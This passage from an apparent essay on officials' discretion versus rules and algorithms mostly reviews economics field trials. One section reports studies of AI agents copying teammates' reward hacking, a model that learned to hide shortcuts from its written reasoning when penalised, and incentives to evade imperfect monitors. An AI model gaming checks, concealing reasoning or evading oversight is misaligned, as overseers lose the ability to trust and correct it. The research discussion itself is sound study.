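| Two reward models trained on the labellers' choices | 14% and 21% |
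| Two language models trained with those reward models | 44% and 71% |
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 | 35% to 53% |

The reward models learned the labellers' priorities fairly well, but the language models trained with them did not. Part of this gap may come from the method, because training changed what the language models wrote, while the researchers measured which of two existing answers the models picked. All these models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

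A list of principles does not determine which should prevail when they conflict. If the council told an AI system to relieve serious hardship, prevent fraud and treat claimants alike, the system would have to rank these aims whenever they conflicted. Its ranking might partly reflect the choices of labellers who had never heard of the fund, and partly a training process that distorted those choices. Adding principles would give guidance in more cases, but would probably also create more conflicts. Bovens and Zouridis found that automation moved discretion from officials to designers. Here some of it moves further, to labellers the council's designer has never met.

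The council could at least find out how the system ranks the council's aims. It could write a hundred claims in which those aims conflict, see which aim the system favours in each, and ask councillors whether they agree. That would be hard to do with an officer, who might decide test claims more carefully than real ones.

### Agents that copy a cheat

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. Developers often train them by rewarding them for passing automated checks, which can give them something like a stake in the result. Agents trained this way sometimes pass a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is a case of Goodhart's law.

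*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies whether agents learn reward hacking from one another. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a separate session of one of six leading models. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions forbade them to get around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the fault.

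Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. Others worked in teams that shared a record of each member's work, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. These figures are for one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and other models varied widely. In a later experiment, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

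Vaid considers two explanations. The agents may have taken acceptance as permission, or the cheat may simply have shown them a solution that worked. Two results support the first explanation. When he told agents working alone that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do it. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Another experiment supports the second explanation. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

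A warning from an honest agent in the team's chat helped if it came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. In that case 20 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 82 per cent when the record already marked it as accepted. Seeing an accepted cheat also affected later behaviour in the same conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents that had seen one went on to cheat, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference nearly disappeared.

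Zacka and Vredenburgh value a mixture of officials because colleagues can correct one another. In Vaid's teams, colleagues mostly spread the misconduct, although a timely warning corrected some of it. If the council used many agents that could consult past decisions, one improper payment that passed an automatic check might become a precedent for others. A test of a model on its own, like Posner and Saran's, would not reveal this risk.

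The tasks were all programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so nobody knows how often the same thing would happen with claims. Misconduct also occurs outside programming. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe cases in which leading models acting as agents assisted fraud and mislabelled material, as well as sabotaging code. Case studies like these do not show how common such failures are.

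Newer models may behave better. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Good results from agents working alone would not be enough to reassure the council, because most of Vaid's agents also behaved well alone.

### When admitting a shortcut costs points

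Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and supervisors can read it to look for shortcuts. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google accidentally penalised a model in a training run when its written reasoning revealed a shortcut. Open mention of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

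*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 per cent during training. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the model's silence about shortcuts, though this is only one pair of runs.

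Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently, and that the total then rose by 26 per cent, as the signs of shortcuts in its solutions did. By the end it would have taken 126, about 46 of them silently. A supervisor who judged the model by its notes would have seen a large improvement while its conduct got worse.

The result suggests that an agent's stated reasons are useful evidence of its motives only while it is not penalised for admitting bad ones. If the council reprimanded the hardship officer each time she wrote "my cousin" in a file, she would soon stop writing it, but she might still pay her cousin. The council would do better to penalise the payment, not the note. Google similarly does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. This policy is easier to apply to software than to an officer, who will expect an honest note to count against her whatever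 the council promises.

The model may not have planned to hide anything. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns a higher score, and saying nothing about a shortcut scored higher than admitting it. *why do models task game* finds that models that misreport their work often show no plan to deceive in their reasoning, and leaves open whether they intend to deceive or follow a habit that happens to mislead. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, doubts that today's incidents come from models with coherent long-term schemes. But in The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, he warns that a model with a long-term goal of its own could behave exactly like one that was only gaming a test. Behavior alone might therefore not reveal the motive, which was also the council's difficulty with its officer's refusals.

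### Fixed rules and trained agents

A hand-written table of payments raises no such doubt, because it has no aims. Whatever its designer's motives, the table gains nothing from a refusal and works the same way whether or not an auditor is watching.

Developers train an agent by rewarding results rather than by writing out its aims, so they have to infer from its behaviour what aims, if any, it has learned. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives this creates when an imperfect monitor checks for broken safety rules. Suppose an agent earns 4 points for a task if it keeps the rules and 10 if it breaks them, but loses 20 points if the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches one violation in five, breaking the rules earns 6 points on average, so training favours it. If the monitor catches two in five, the average falls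 to 2 and training favours keeping the rules.

A corrupt official could make the same calculation, and better monitoring is the obvious remedy for both. Baum accepts that monitoring helps, but argues that further training can also make the agent better at escaping it. An agent that can tell safety training from ordinary work may also learn to respect the rules only during the training. Baum argues from incentives and does not show how often agents learn this. Claude Opus 5.5's record in Vaid's experiments suggests that agents do not inevitably learn it.

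Many systems fall between a table and an agent. A model that predicts payments from past cases may reproduce the old officers' prejudices, but it takes no actions that could conceal them. A language model that gives one verdict on one file, as GPT-4o did in the war crimes case, is similar. Doubts about motive become more serious when a system can look up records, consult other agents and take many steps towards a result that someone has rewarded it for reaching. A council that replaces its officer with a trained agent may therefore be unable to fully observe the new decision-maker's conduct.

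An auditor could use the design of the war crimes experiment to check such an agent without relying on its stated reasons. The auditor would submit the same claim twice, changing only the claimant's part of town, and compare the payments. An officer would soon notice identical families, but software can process each claim without remembering the last. Baum's warning applies here too, since an agent might recognise a test, so the auditor should also examine a random sample of real payments. If even that seems too uncertain, the council could have the AI system propose improvements to the table and let councillors decide which to adopt. The council would then use the fixed table to decide claims, so the agent could not favour anyone in a particular case.

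## Field experiments with officials

Laboratory games show how students and online volunteers react to control, but officials have careers to protect and may have spent years learning which cases deserve attention. To study them at work, economists have persuaded governments to change their procedures in some offices, districts or cases, usually chosen at random, and leave the others unchanged. Some of these trials gave officials more discretion, and others replaced some of it with a formula or a machine.

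### Buying paper in Punjab

In the Pakistani province of Punjab, every government office has a procurement officer who buys its stationery and cleaning products. Before he can pay a supplier, he needs approval from the local branch of the Accountant General, the auditor in the model of officers and monitors described earlier. The auditor can keep asking for more documents, which may delay payment for months. When Bandiera and colleagues asked officers what would seriously damage their careers, far more named incomplete paperwork than overpaying.

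In June 2014 the researchers randomly assigned 688 offices in 26 districts to four groups, and 587 took part. One group received more autonomy, one performance pay, one both and one neither. Officers with more autonomy got 100,000 rupees (about 1,000 dollars) in cash to spend without prior approval. For their other purchases, the finance department issued a checklist of the only documents the auditor could demand. Under performance pay, a committee ranked officers by value for money, and the top three-quarters received bonuses of half a month's to two months' salary.

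Prices are a fair measure of an officer's work only if all officers buy the same thing. The researchers therefore recorded detailed features of more than 21,000 purchases of 25 ordinary items, and visited offices at random to check that the goods matched the records.

Autonomy cut prices by 9 per cent, and the saving from this small group of offices would have paid for running five schools. Performance pay alone lowered prices by about 3 per cent, a difference that could have been due to chance. Officers in all the groups bought much the same kinds of goods, so the savings did not come from choosing worse ones. Extremely high prices did not become more common under autonomy, though one would expect them to if some officers had used their freedom to steal on a large scale.

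The effects of autonomy and performance pay depended on the auditor. Unspent budgets in Punjab expire at the end of June, so an auditor who holds up approvals until then has great power over the officers. Bandiera and colleagues treated a high share of approvals in June as a sign of an obstructive auditor. Autonomy made no difference to prices where that share was below 22 per cent, but lowered them by up to 20 per cent where it was highest. Performance pay, by contrast, cut prices by about 6 per cent where auditors approved purchases promptly and had no effect where they left about half of approvals until June.

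The researchers decided on this comparison only after the trial had started, so it deserves less confidence than the overall result. But the officers' reports of how they spent their time support it, since those with more autonomy spent extra time on procurement mainly where the auditor was slow. Another possible explanation is that suppliers charge more when they expect to wait for their money. Bandiera and colleagues calculate that this could explain the whole saving only if suppliers charged interest of 242 per cent a year.

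This doesn't require the officers to be especially honest. If an officer and an auditor can both demand a cut, the price includes two cuts. Removing one lowers the price, even if the person still taking a cut is no more honest than the other.

The trial is good evidence for trusting officers over obstructive auditors, but weaker evidence for discretion in general. The checklist was a rule that worked by taking discretion away from the auditor, and the officers still faced a full audit after the year ended. They were also buying things like printer paper, for which anyone can find out the going price. It is harder to check a hardship officer's claim that the cousin she favoured seemed desperate. The trial also kept the same people in their posts, and Bandiera and colleagues point out that a permanent change might attract officers who want the freedom for their own benefit.

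### Choosing whom to inspect

Until 2018, tax inspectors in Senegal chose which firms to audit without a fixed formula. A dishonest inspector could leave a friend's firm off the list or threaten another firm with an audit. The tax authority then agreed to use a risk score to choose about half the cases.

Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022) explain the score in *How to target enforcement at scale?* It is based on discrepancies between a firm's tax return and other records, such as customs data suggesting that the firm sold more than it declared, and on anomalies, such as a profit margin far below those of similar firms. Each discrepancy or anomaly adds points according to its size, discrepancies count for more, and the score is the total over four years. The researchers chose a simple formula over machine learning partly so that inspectors could understand it, and partly because they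 had few past audit results to train a model on.

Inspectors proposed cases first, without knowing which firms the score would select. The score was then used to select the same number of firms in each tax office. *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr 2018), the trial's registration, lists 317 full audits, in which a team visits the firm, and 798 short audits, which a single inspector does at a desk. Some of the short audits went to randomly chosen firms. The other firms were not randomly assigned to the two methods, because the purpose was to compare the firms each method would choose.

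*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the audits chosen by the score were 17 percentage points less likely to take place, detected 47 per cent less evasion and were less cost-effective. They also did not reduce corruption.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The World Bank's record of the data and code, Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*, also gives 17 points and 47 per cent. But another version of the paper, issued by Bachas and colleagues through the Centre for Economic Policy Research, gives 18 points and 89 per cent. The 2022 version, which used incomplete audit results, found that the two methods uncovered evasion at about the same rate. In their review for the World Bank, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reran the code and reproduced every main table and figure in *Algorithms and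 Bureaucrats*, but they did not discuss why the estimates differ. It is therefore safer to conclude that the score failed to beat the inspectors than to rely on a particular margin.

Bachas and colleagues attribute the result to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. Records from third parties, such as customs, covered only about 28 per cent of taxpayers. An inspector might know that a restaurant reporting few sales is full every night. The researchers estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately. Newer software could read more kinds of document but could not supply records that nobody had kept.

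The comparison also put the score at some disadvantage. The inspectors carried out the audits themselves, from lists that marked the cases selected by the score as "New methods". If they searched harder in the firms they had picked, the score would look worse than it was. The trial therefore measures how well the score worked when used by inspectors who had not chosen it. A tax authority that adopts a score will usually have the same problem.

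Even with the score, inspectors decided whether to start an audit, how hard to look and what to report. A firm could offer a bribe at any of these stages, which makes the result on corruption less surprising.

Officials in the Indian state of Gujarat also seem to have known which factories to inspect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports on a trial with the state's environmental regulator, which inspects factories for pollution. The regulator continued to choose its usual inspections, while the researchers had inspectors visit a randomly chosen group of factories more often, whether or not the regulator suspected them. These factories complied with the law only slightly better than the rest. Bandiera and colleagues summarise the finding as higher costs without less pollution.

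The regulator spread its own inspections very unevenly. Half the factories received fewer than one a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues used records of these inspections to model how factories respond to them, and estimated that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. If this estimate is right, bribery cannot have been the main effect of visiting the worst polluters so often, though the visits might also have suited an inspector looking for bribes.

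The estimate depends on the model, because the trial added random inspections without removing those the regulator chose. Random selection is also easy to improve on, so the trial shows that the regulator knew something useful, but not that it would have outperformed a good formula. A formula based on past pollution readings might also have found the dirtiest factories. Duflo and colleagues thought the regulator's information was poor enough that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

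Managers may also have useful knowledge of their own staff. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) studied the handling of environmental enforcement cases in Peru. When an automated procedure replaced managers in assigning cases to analysts, the share completed on time fell by 5 percentage points, because the managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts. Suggesting a completion date for each case raised the share by about 4 percentage points. The suggested dates added a little structure while still letting managers use their knowledge to match cases with analysts.

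### Valuing houses in Dakar

The Senegalese tax authority had the opposite experience with an algorithm for valuing property. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods of Dakar, with more than 41,600 properties, into two equal groups. In one group, officials used their own judgement to estimate the annual rent each property could earn, which is the basis of the tax. In the other, an algorithm estimated the rent from satellite images and from features that officials had recorded. The researchers also tried a version that needed no input from officials because it used only the property's location and built area. Certified assessors valued 2,289 properties as a benchmark.

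The first algorithm reduced the average gap from the benchmark by 45 per cent, and the simpler one reduced it by 56 per cent. Officials had undervalued most properties, especially expensive ones. The tax code implied a rate of 4.4 per cent for the cheapest fifth of properties and 8.6 per cent for the most expensive fifth, but because of the undervaluation the effective rates were 3.8 and 1.7 per cent. The simpler algorithm raised the rate for the most expensive fifth to 6.6 per cent.

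The researchers conclude that officials undervalued expensive properties because they lacked knowledge, not because they were colluding with owners. These tax rates alone would suggest bribery, since the owners of villas had the most to gain from a low valuation. To test this, the researchers showed officials photographs of properties and asked what they were worth. The officials again undervalued the expensive ones, although they could not profit from doing so. In the field, the pattern was similar whether or not they had met the owner. Sympathy also affected their valuations. They valued the same pictured property 31 per cent lower when the description said its owner was retired.

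The problem was therefore mostly error rather than moral hazard, and stricter supervision would probably have done little to correct it. Training, experience and better selection of staff would not have helped much either, according to Knebelmann and colleagues. The algorithm was worth having even though the officials were not corrupt. The simpler version of the algorithm did better than the first partly because officials had entered some features wrongly. The housing survey in Los Angeles had a similar weakness.

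Officials were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest properties. Their accuracy came closer to the algorithm's when they met the owner or when the property was rented. For a government that particularly wants to avoid overtaxing poorer owners, the researchers suggest leaving the cheapest fifth of properties to officials and using the simpler algorithm for the rest.

The algorithm succeeded here, when the audit score had failed, partly because its designers could calibrate it on 4,916 professional valuations. The designers of the audit score had no equivalent data, since they could not observe how much tax each firm was really evading. The officials in Dakar also knew little about rents, so they were easier to outperform than the highly skilled tax inspectors. Finally, tax evasion is harder to detect than a large house, which is easy to see from above, because firms that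 evade tax try to look ordinary.

The researchers used the assessors' values both to calibrate the algorithm and to evaluate it, which could have made it look more accurate than it was. They therefore tested it on properties not used to calibrate it, and built another version from values collected in surveys. That version was less accurate but still outperformed the officials.

### Fingerprints at the ration shop

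The people affected by automation in Jharkhand, another Indian state, had much more to lose. India's Public Distribution System sells grain to poor households at 80 to 90 per cent below the market price. The licensed dealers who run its shops can make a large profit by selling the grain on the open market instead. By one estimate, 44 per cent of Jharkhand's grain was diverted this way in 2011–12.

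The state government tried to stop this in two steps, which Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020) evaluated in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*. The government first gave dealers a machine that checked customers' fingerprints against Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system, and recorded each sale. Later, in a step the researchers call reconciliation, it used those records to calculate how much grain each shop should still have and reduced the next delivery accordingly.

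The researchers could randomise only the first step. Of 132 sub-districts, 87 received the machines from August 2016 and 45 the following spring. They compared official records of the grain sent out with what nearly 4,000 households said they had received.

Before reconciliation, about 20 per cent of the value of the goods sent out was not reaching households in the comparison areas, and the fingerprint check alone did not reduce this loss. The check could not stop a dealer from giving a real customer four kilos and recording five. It might have exposed households that existed only on paper, but these made up at most 3 per cent of the list.

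The check also made rations harder to collect. Households spent 17 per cent more time and money collecting them, and wasted trips to the shop doubled. The share of households that received nothing in a given month rose by 2.4 percentage points, equivalent to nearly 300,000 people. That estimate is only marginally significant, but the harm was clearer among the 23 per cent of households whose ration cards had not yet been linked to an Aadhaar number. These households were poorer and less educated than the others, and the share that received nothing rose by 10 percentage points. Dealers had no manual override that let them serve such a family, even one they might have known for years.

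Reconciliation reduced grain diversion, but it shut out far more people. Suppose a shop receives 100 kilos a month, sells 85 to its customers and diverts 15. After eight months, the digital records show 120 kilos in stock, so the government sends nothing the next month. If the dealer has already sold those 120 kilos elsewhere, his customers get no grain that month.

In July 2017, the first month of reconciliation, the value of the grain sent to areas with eleven months of records fell by 37 per cent. Households bore about a third of this reduction, and the rest came from less diversion. In areas with only two months of records, the value fell by 19 per cent, and households bore about a fifth of the reduction. Across the state, an estimated 1.2 to 1.7 million more people received nothing that month. Together with those excluded by the fingerprint check, 1.5 to 2 million people lost their benefits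 at some point. Dealers and households disliked reconciliation so much that the government paused it after four months, but resumed it the following year.

Because reconciliation began everywhere at once, the researchers had to estimate from earlier trends what would have happened without it. Their estimate is plausible because there was no similar drop in deliveries of sugar, salt and kerosene, which the new calculation did not cover.

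Reconciliation also gave customers a reason to help falsify the records, because the more grain a shop recorded as sold, the more the government sent it the next month. Households used their fingerprints to confirm larger purchases than they later reported to interviewers.

### Pain without gain?

In 2017, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors asked whether Jharkhand's biometric checks amounted to "pain without gain". Another critic, the economist Reetika Khera, argued that making Aadhaar compulsory for benefits undermined the right to life. The government pointed to lower spending as evidence that the system reduced fraud.

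Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that both sides were partly right. Their results for the fingerprint check alone support the critics. But they see the check as preparation for reconciliation, which did reduce diversion, and they blame most of the exclusion on how the state managed the change. They estimate that if the state had written off the grain already missing, reconciliation could have cut diversion by 77 per cent without reducing what households received.

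This estimate extrapolates from shops with different amounts of missing grain to a shop with none, so it is less reliable than a direct test. The critics could also reply that reconciliation required sales records but not necessarily fingerprints. Muralidharan and colleagues accept that the state could in principle have authenticated the records another way.

The first month's figures probably overstate the gain as well. In the areas with the longest records, measured diversion fell by about 120 rupees per ration card, although only about 86 rupees had been going missing each month. This suggests that some dealers were handing out grain they had stored earlier. Over the four months, diversion averaged about 44 rupees less than before, roughly half of the earlier loss. The reduction was still substantial, but households lost almost as much.

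The strongest evidence for the researchers' position comes from their earlier trial in Andhra Pradesh, another Indian state, where biometric cards for welfare payments reduced losses without harming legitimate recipients. The state introduced the cards over several years and let officials pay people manually if the cards did not work. Two years after the launch, fewer than half of payments used biometric checks. Corruption can therefore fall even when dishonest officials could abuse a manual override, at least when the state does not try to remove every opportunity for abuse at once.

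### What officials knew and who paid for mistakes

| Trial | What people on the spot knew that the rule did not | Evidence of corruption | Who bore the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punjab, office supplies | Local suppliers and their prices | Indirect, from slow auditors | Taxpayers |
| Senegal, tax audits | Signs of evasion missing from the records | No reduction when the score chose cases | The treasury, and honest firms facing needless audits |
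| Gujarat, factory inspections | Which factories were probably dirtiest | Not part of the comparison | People exposed to the pollution |
| Jharkhand, food rations | Which customers were genuine | About a fifth of value missing before reconciliation | Poor households |

These trials suggest that the amount of corruption is a poor guide to whether a government should remove discretion. Officials in Dakar showed little sign of collusion, but an algorithm did much better because the officials did not know what houses were worth. Inspectors in Senegal had opportunities for corruption but still found more evasion than the score did.

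The effect of tighter controls also depends on who is corrupt and whether they can pass their losses on. When Jharkhand tightened its controls, dealers lost income and recovered some of it from customers who could not go elsewhere. In Punjab, the worst obstruction came from auditors whose job was to prevent abuse. Bandiera and colleagues cite cross-country research by Erica Bosio and others, which found that strict procurement laws help in most poor countries and do harm in richer ones. The Punjab trial shows that even in a poorer country, the result depends on who enforces the law.

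After Jharkhand introduced the fingerprint check, the average value households received barely changed, but some families stopped receiving anything. The squared loss in the delegation models would give those families extra weight. A food programme needs a much better override than an audit programme does, because a missed ration can leave a family hungry, while a missed tax audit loses the treasury some revenue.

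The council's hardship fund shares features with several of these trials. Claimants depend on it as the households in Jharkhand depended on their ration shops. The council could find out whether its officer is more like the knowledgeable inspectors or the ill-informed valuers in Dakar. It could send experienced assessors to visit a random sample of claimants, including some whom the officer had refused, and compare their judgements with hers and with the table's results. The visits would cost money, but the council could not learn the same thing from its accounts. In Jharkhand, officials often took lower spending as proof of less corruption, and only the interviews with households showed how much of the saving came from people receiving less food.

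## Records of wider discretion and of overrides

Few governments would let researchers randomly vary how much freedom officials have to award large contracts or jail defendants. Administrative records can partly substitute for such experiments because they cover many thousands of real decisions, including some by officials who would have behaved better in an experiment. To use these records, economists look for something that changed officials' freedom for reasons unrelated to the case, such as a new law or the rota that determines which judge is on duty. They call such studies quasi-experimental.

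### Contracts just below the limit

Many countries require public bodies to hold an open auction, in which any eligible firm can bid, for contracts above a certain value. Below that threshold, buyers may choose which firms to invite. Comparing contracts just above and just below the threshold, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, seems a simple way to test the effect of this discretion. If the threshold is 25 million forints, a contract worth 24.9 million should closely resemble one worth 25.1 million, so any jump in price between them ought to come from the buyer's freedom to choose bidders.

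The design fails if buyers can choose which side of the threshold they are on. They often can, because the agency buying something also estimates its cost. An office that needs printers worth 27 million forints can order slightly fewer and avoid the auction. The contracts just below the threshold then include many from buyers who wanted to avoid competition, and those buyers may differ from the rest.

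From 2011, public buyers in Hungary needed to invite only three firms to bid on contracts below 25 million forints (about 90,000 dollars), except in construction. Szucs (2017), in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, examined about 51,000 contracts from 2009 to 2014. After the reform, the share of contracts in which the buyer picked the bidders rose from about 3.5 per cent to more than half. There was a large spike in the number of contracts just below 25 million forints and a matching shortage just above it. According to *Below the radar*, by the Hungarian news site Atlatszo, contracts just under the limit brought well-informed suppliers almost 6 billion forints.

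Prices relative to the agency's own estimate were 9 per cent higher just below the threshold than just above it, and the winning firms were about 32 per cent less productive. Szucs compared open auctions before and after the reform at different contract values to separate the effect of discretion from the effect of which buyers sought it. Far above the threshold, a buyer would have had to cut an order drastically to avoid an auction, so the mix of buyers hardly changed. Nearer the threshold many buyers left, and Szucs inferred from the change in the remaining auctions that those buyers tended to be ones who would have ended up with less productive firms even in an auction. After allowing for this, Szucs found that discretion itself raised prices by 6 to 8 per cent and lowered the winners' productivity by 10 to 12 per cent, about a third of the raw productivity gap.

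The spike also shows how much buyers valued their freedom, since they had to buy less to get it. When a firm with political connections took part, buyers would give up an extra 25 percentage points of the contract's value. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024), likewise finds higher prices, less productive winners and an advantage for firms connected to the governing party.

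The delegation models assume that an officer cannot alter a case to bring it within her limits. Hungarian buyers could, and the most wasteful ones shrank their contracts to qualify, which unexpectedly reduced the money they wasted. Szucs's simulations suggest that a threshold below 15 million forints would have raised average productivity for this reason, and that the best threshold was about 6 million. But auctions are slower and cost more to run, so an agency that counted its staff's time might prefer a higher threshold.

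If the council let its hardship officer approve payments of less than 300 euros without a second signature, it could check for a spike in payments at 299. A spike would show that she was avoiding the second signature, but not why. She might be hiding favours, or reducing payments by a few euros so that families got the money sooner.

### Freedom with enough bidders

Italy also lets officials negotiate contracts below a set value with firms they have invited. Lawmakers raised the limit to 500,000 euros in 2008 and to 1 million in 2011, and the share of public works contracts that officials negotiated rose from 10 per cent in 2006 to 60 per cent in 2012. Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues (2025), in *Rules, discretion, and corruption in procurement*, studied whether such freedom helps corrupt firms. They linked more than 200,000 public works contracts to a confidential police database. Italy's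 internal intelligence agency searched the database for company owners, managers and procurement officials whom the police had investigated for corruption or related offences. Firms with an investigated owner or manager had won 17 per cent of the contracts.

An earlier version, *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (2020), reports that negotiated contracts were no more likely than open auctions to go to investigated firms. But an investigated firm was 1.9 percentage points more likely to win when officials invited fewer firms than the law required, and 1 point more likely when they scored bids on quality as well as price. In the town of Santa Maria Capua Vetere, officials and business owners had rigged several contracts scored this way. Anyone could bid, but the officials wrote scoring formulas that suited their favoured firms, for example by specifying a particular brand of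 machinery.

Officials under investigation were 2.9 percentage points more likely than others to use one of the two risky methods, but these methods were 1.9 percentage points less common in administrations that employed at least one such official. Decarolis and colleagues suggest that supervisors restrict discretion where they expect abuse, and that corrupt officials use whatever discretion remains.

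They also think Italy's rules may have been too strict. Four in five of the newly negotiated contracts had enough invited bidders, and by their calculation the higher limits increased the share of investigated winners by only 0.05 per cent, compared with a 14 per cent reduction in delays. They argue that voters notice a corruption scandal more readily than a road that opens late, so politicians have a selfish reason to give officials too little freedom. If so, politicians' own moral hazard may be part of the reason they remove discretion.

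The case for more freedom depends on how well police investigations track corruption. An investigated firm may be innocent. In the "clean hands" cases of the 1990s, courts convicted 1,408 of the 2,565 people investigated. A corrupt firm may also escape notice. Investigations often begin when a losing bidder complains, and a negotiated contract has fewer losing bidders, all chosen by the official, so negotiated contracts may look cleaner than they are. The researchers reduced this problem by flagging a firm for all its contracts if the police had ever investigated anyone connected with it, but a firm that relies only on negotiated contracts might never attract a complaint. The earlier version is also inconsistent about whether Italian officials kept contract values just below the thresholds, with one passage reporting such clustering and another denying it.

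### Why the countries differ

The Czech evidence is closer to the Hungarian. Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025), in *Discretion and political favoritism*, studied construction contracts around two changes in the Czech thresholds, in 2012 and 2016. Contracts clustered just below the threshold before and after the changes. Final prices fell where the reforms limited discretion and did not change where the reforms widened it. Contracts that went to politically connected firms showed no gain from the stricter rules.

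| Country | Purchases | Prices | Who benefited from discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Goods and services | Higher with discretion | Firms connected to the governing party |
| Italy | Public works | Higher with discretion, but with shorter delays or smaller overruns | Investigated firms, where officials limited competition |
| Czech Republic | Construction | Lower when the law limited discretion, unchanged when it widened it | Connected firms kept their advantage under stricter rules |

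Both the Hungarian and Italian studies found higher prices where officials had more freedom. Szucs counts this as a loss to taxpayers, while Decarolis and colleagues take it as a sign of better work, since a builder who wins with a very low bid may finish late or demand more money afterwards. That explanation is plausible for a bridge, which can go wrong in many ways after the contract is signed, but less so for printers. The Hungarian winners were also less productive, which suggests that buyers were not paying extra for better firms.

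The studies also differed in the kind of favouritism they looked for. A firm with a former minister on its board may win contracts without anyone investigating it, so a study of police records could miss the favouritism that Szucs found. Some of the contrast between the two countries might disappear if researchers used both measures in each country.

Competition is probably another part of the explanation. Hungarian buyers could satisfy the law by inviting a favoured firm and two others that had no chance. Italian officials invited an average of seven firms for negotiated contracts, and it is harder to find six firms willing to lose. Corruption in Italy was also more common where officials invited too few bidders, which supports this explanation. But officials chose how many firms to invite, so part of that difference may come from differences between the officials themselves.

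These findings are consistent with the trial in Punjab, where giving officers more freedom lowered prices because it took power from obstructive auditors. The Hungarian reform instead freed buyers from having to seek competing bids, which had been keeping prices down.

The Czech results suggest that undoing a rule may not simply reverse its effects. Buyers who have learned to run auctions might keep running them after the law stops requiring them. The two changes may also have affected contracts of different sizes. Either way, if introducing a limit saved money, removing one would not necessarily cost the same amount.

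### Outcomes nobody sees

A procurement threshold gives an official discretion over a whole class of decisions, while the power to override an algorithm lets her depart from it whenever she thinks it is wrong. The value of that power depends on how often she is right.

In 1954, long before courts used software, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons between clinicians and simple statistical formulas, on matters such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas nearly always did at least as well as the clinicians. Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. For example, a formula would predict that a man who goes to the cinema every week will go this week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should predict otherwise. Overrides help if officials can recognise such exceptions, but do harm if officials often see exceptions where there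 are none.

Checking which of these happens is difficult because the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him, and an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It prevents a straightforward comparison between a judge and an algorithm because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, and the records contain no outcome for them.

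Guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released does not help much in comparing judges with an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tried the two extreme assumptions for a group of bail judges: that every jailed defendant would have behaved well, and that every one would have misbehaved. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on the assumption.

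They solved the problem with the judges' rota. In the large American city they studied, chance largely determined which judge heard a case, so the judges saw similar groups of defendants. Suppose one judge releases nearly everyone with a low risk score. The later conduct of those defendants shows how low-scoring defendants behave in general, including those stricter judges would have jailed. Where no judge released everyone with a given score, the researchers extended the trend from the stricter to the more lenient judges. They could then estimate how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had made every decision.

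They also compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, which separates her skill at predicting misconduct from her strictness. A judge who releases 70 per cent of defendants will usually see less misconduct than one who releases 95 per cent, even if she is no better at predicting it.

### Judges who override

The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm scored defendants on factors such as age and criminal record, and recommended jailing about one in six. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime. They overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

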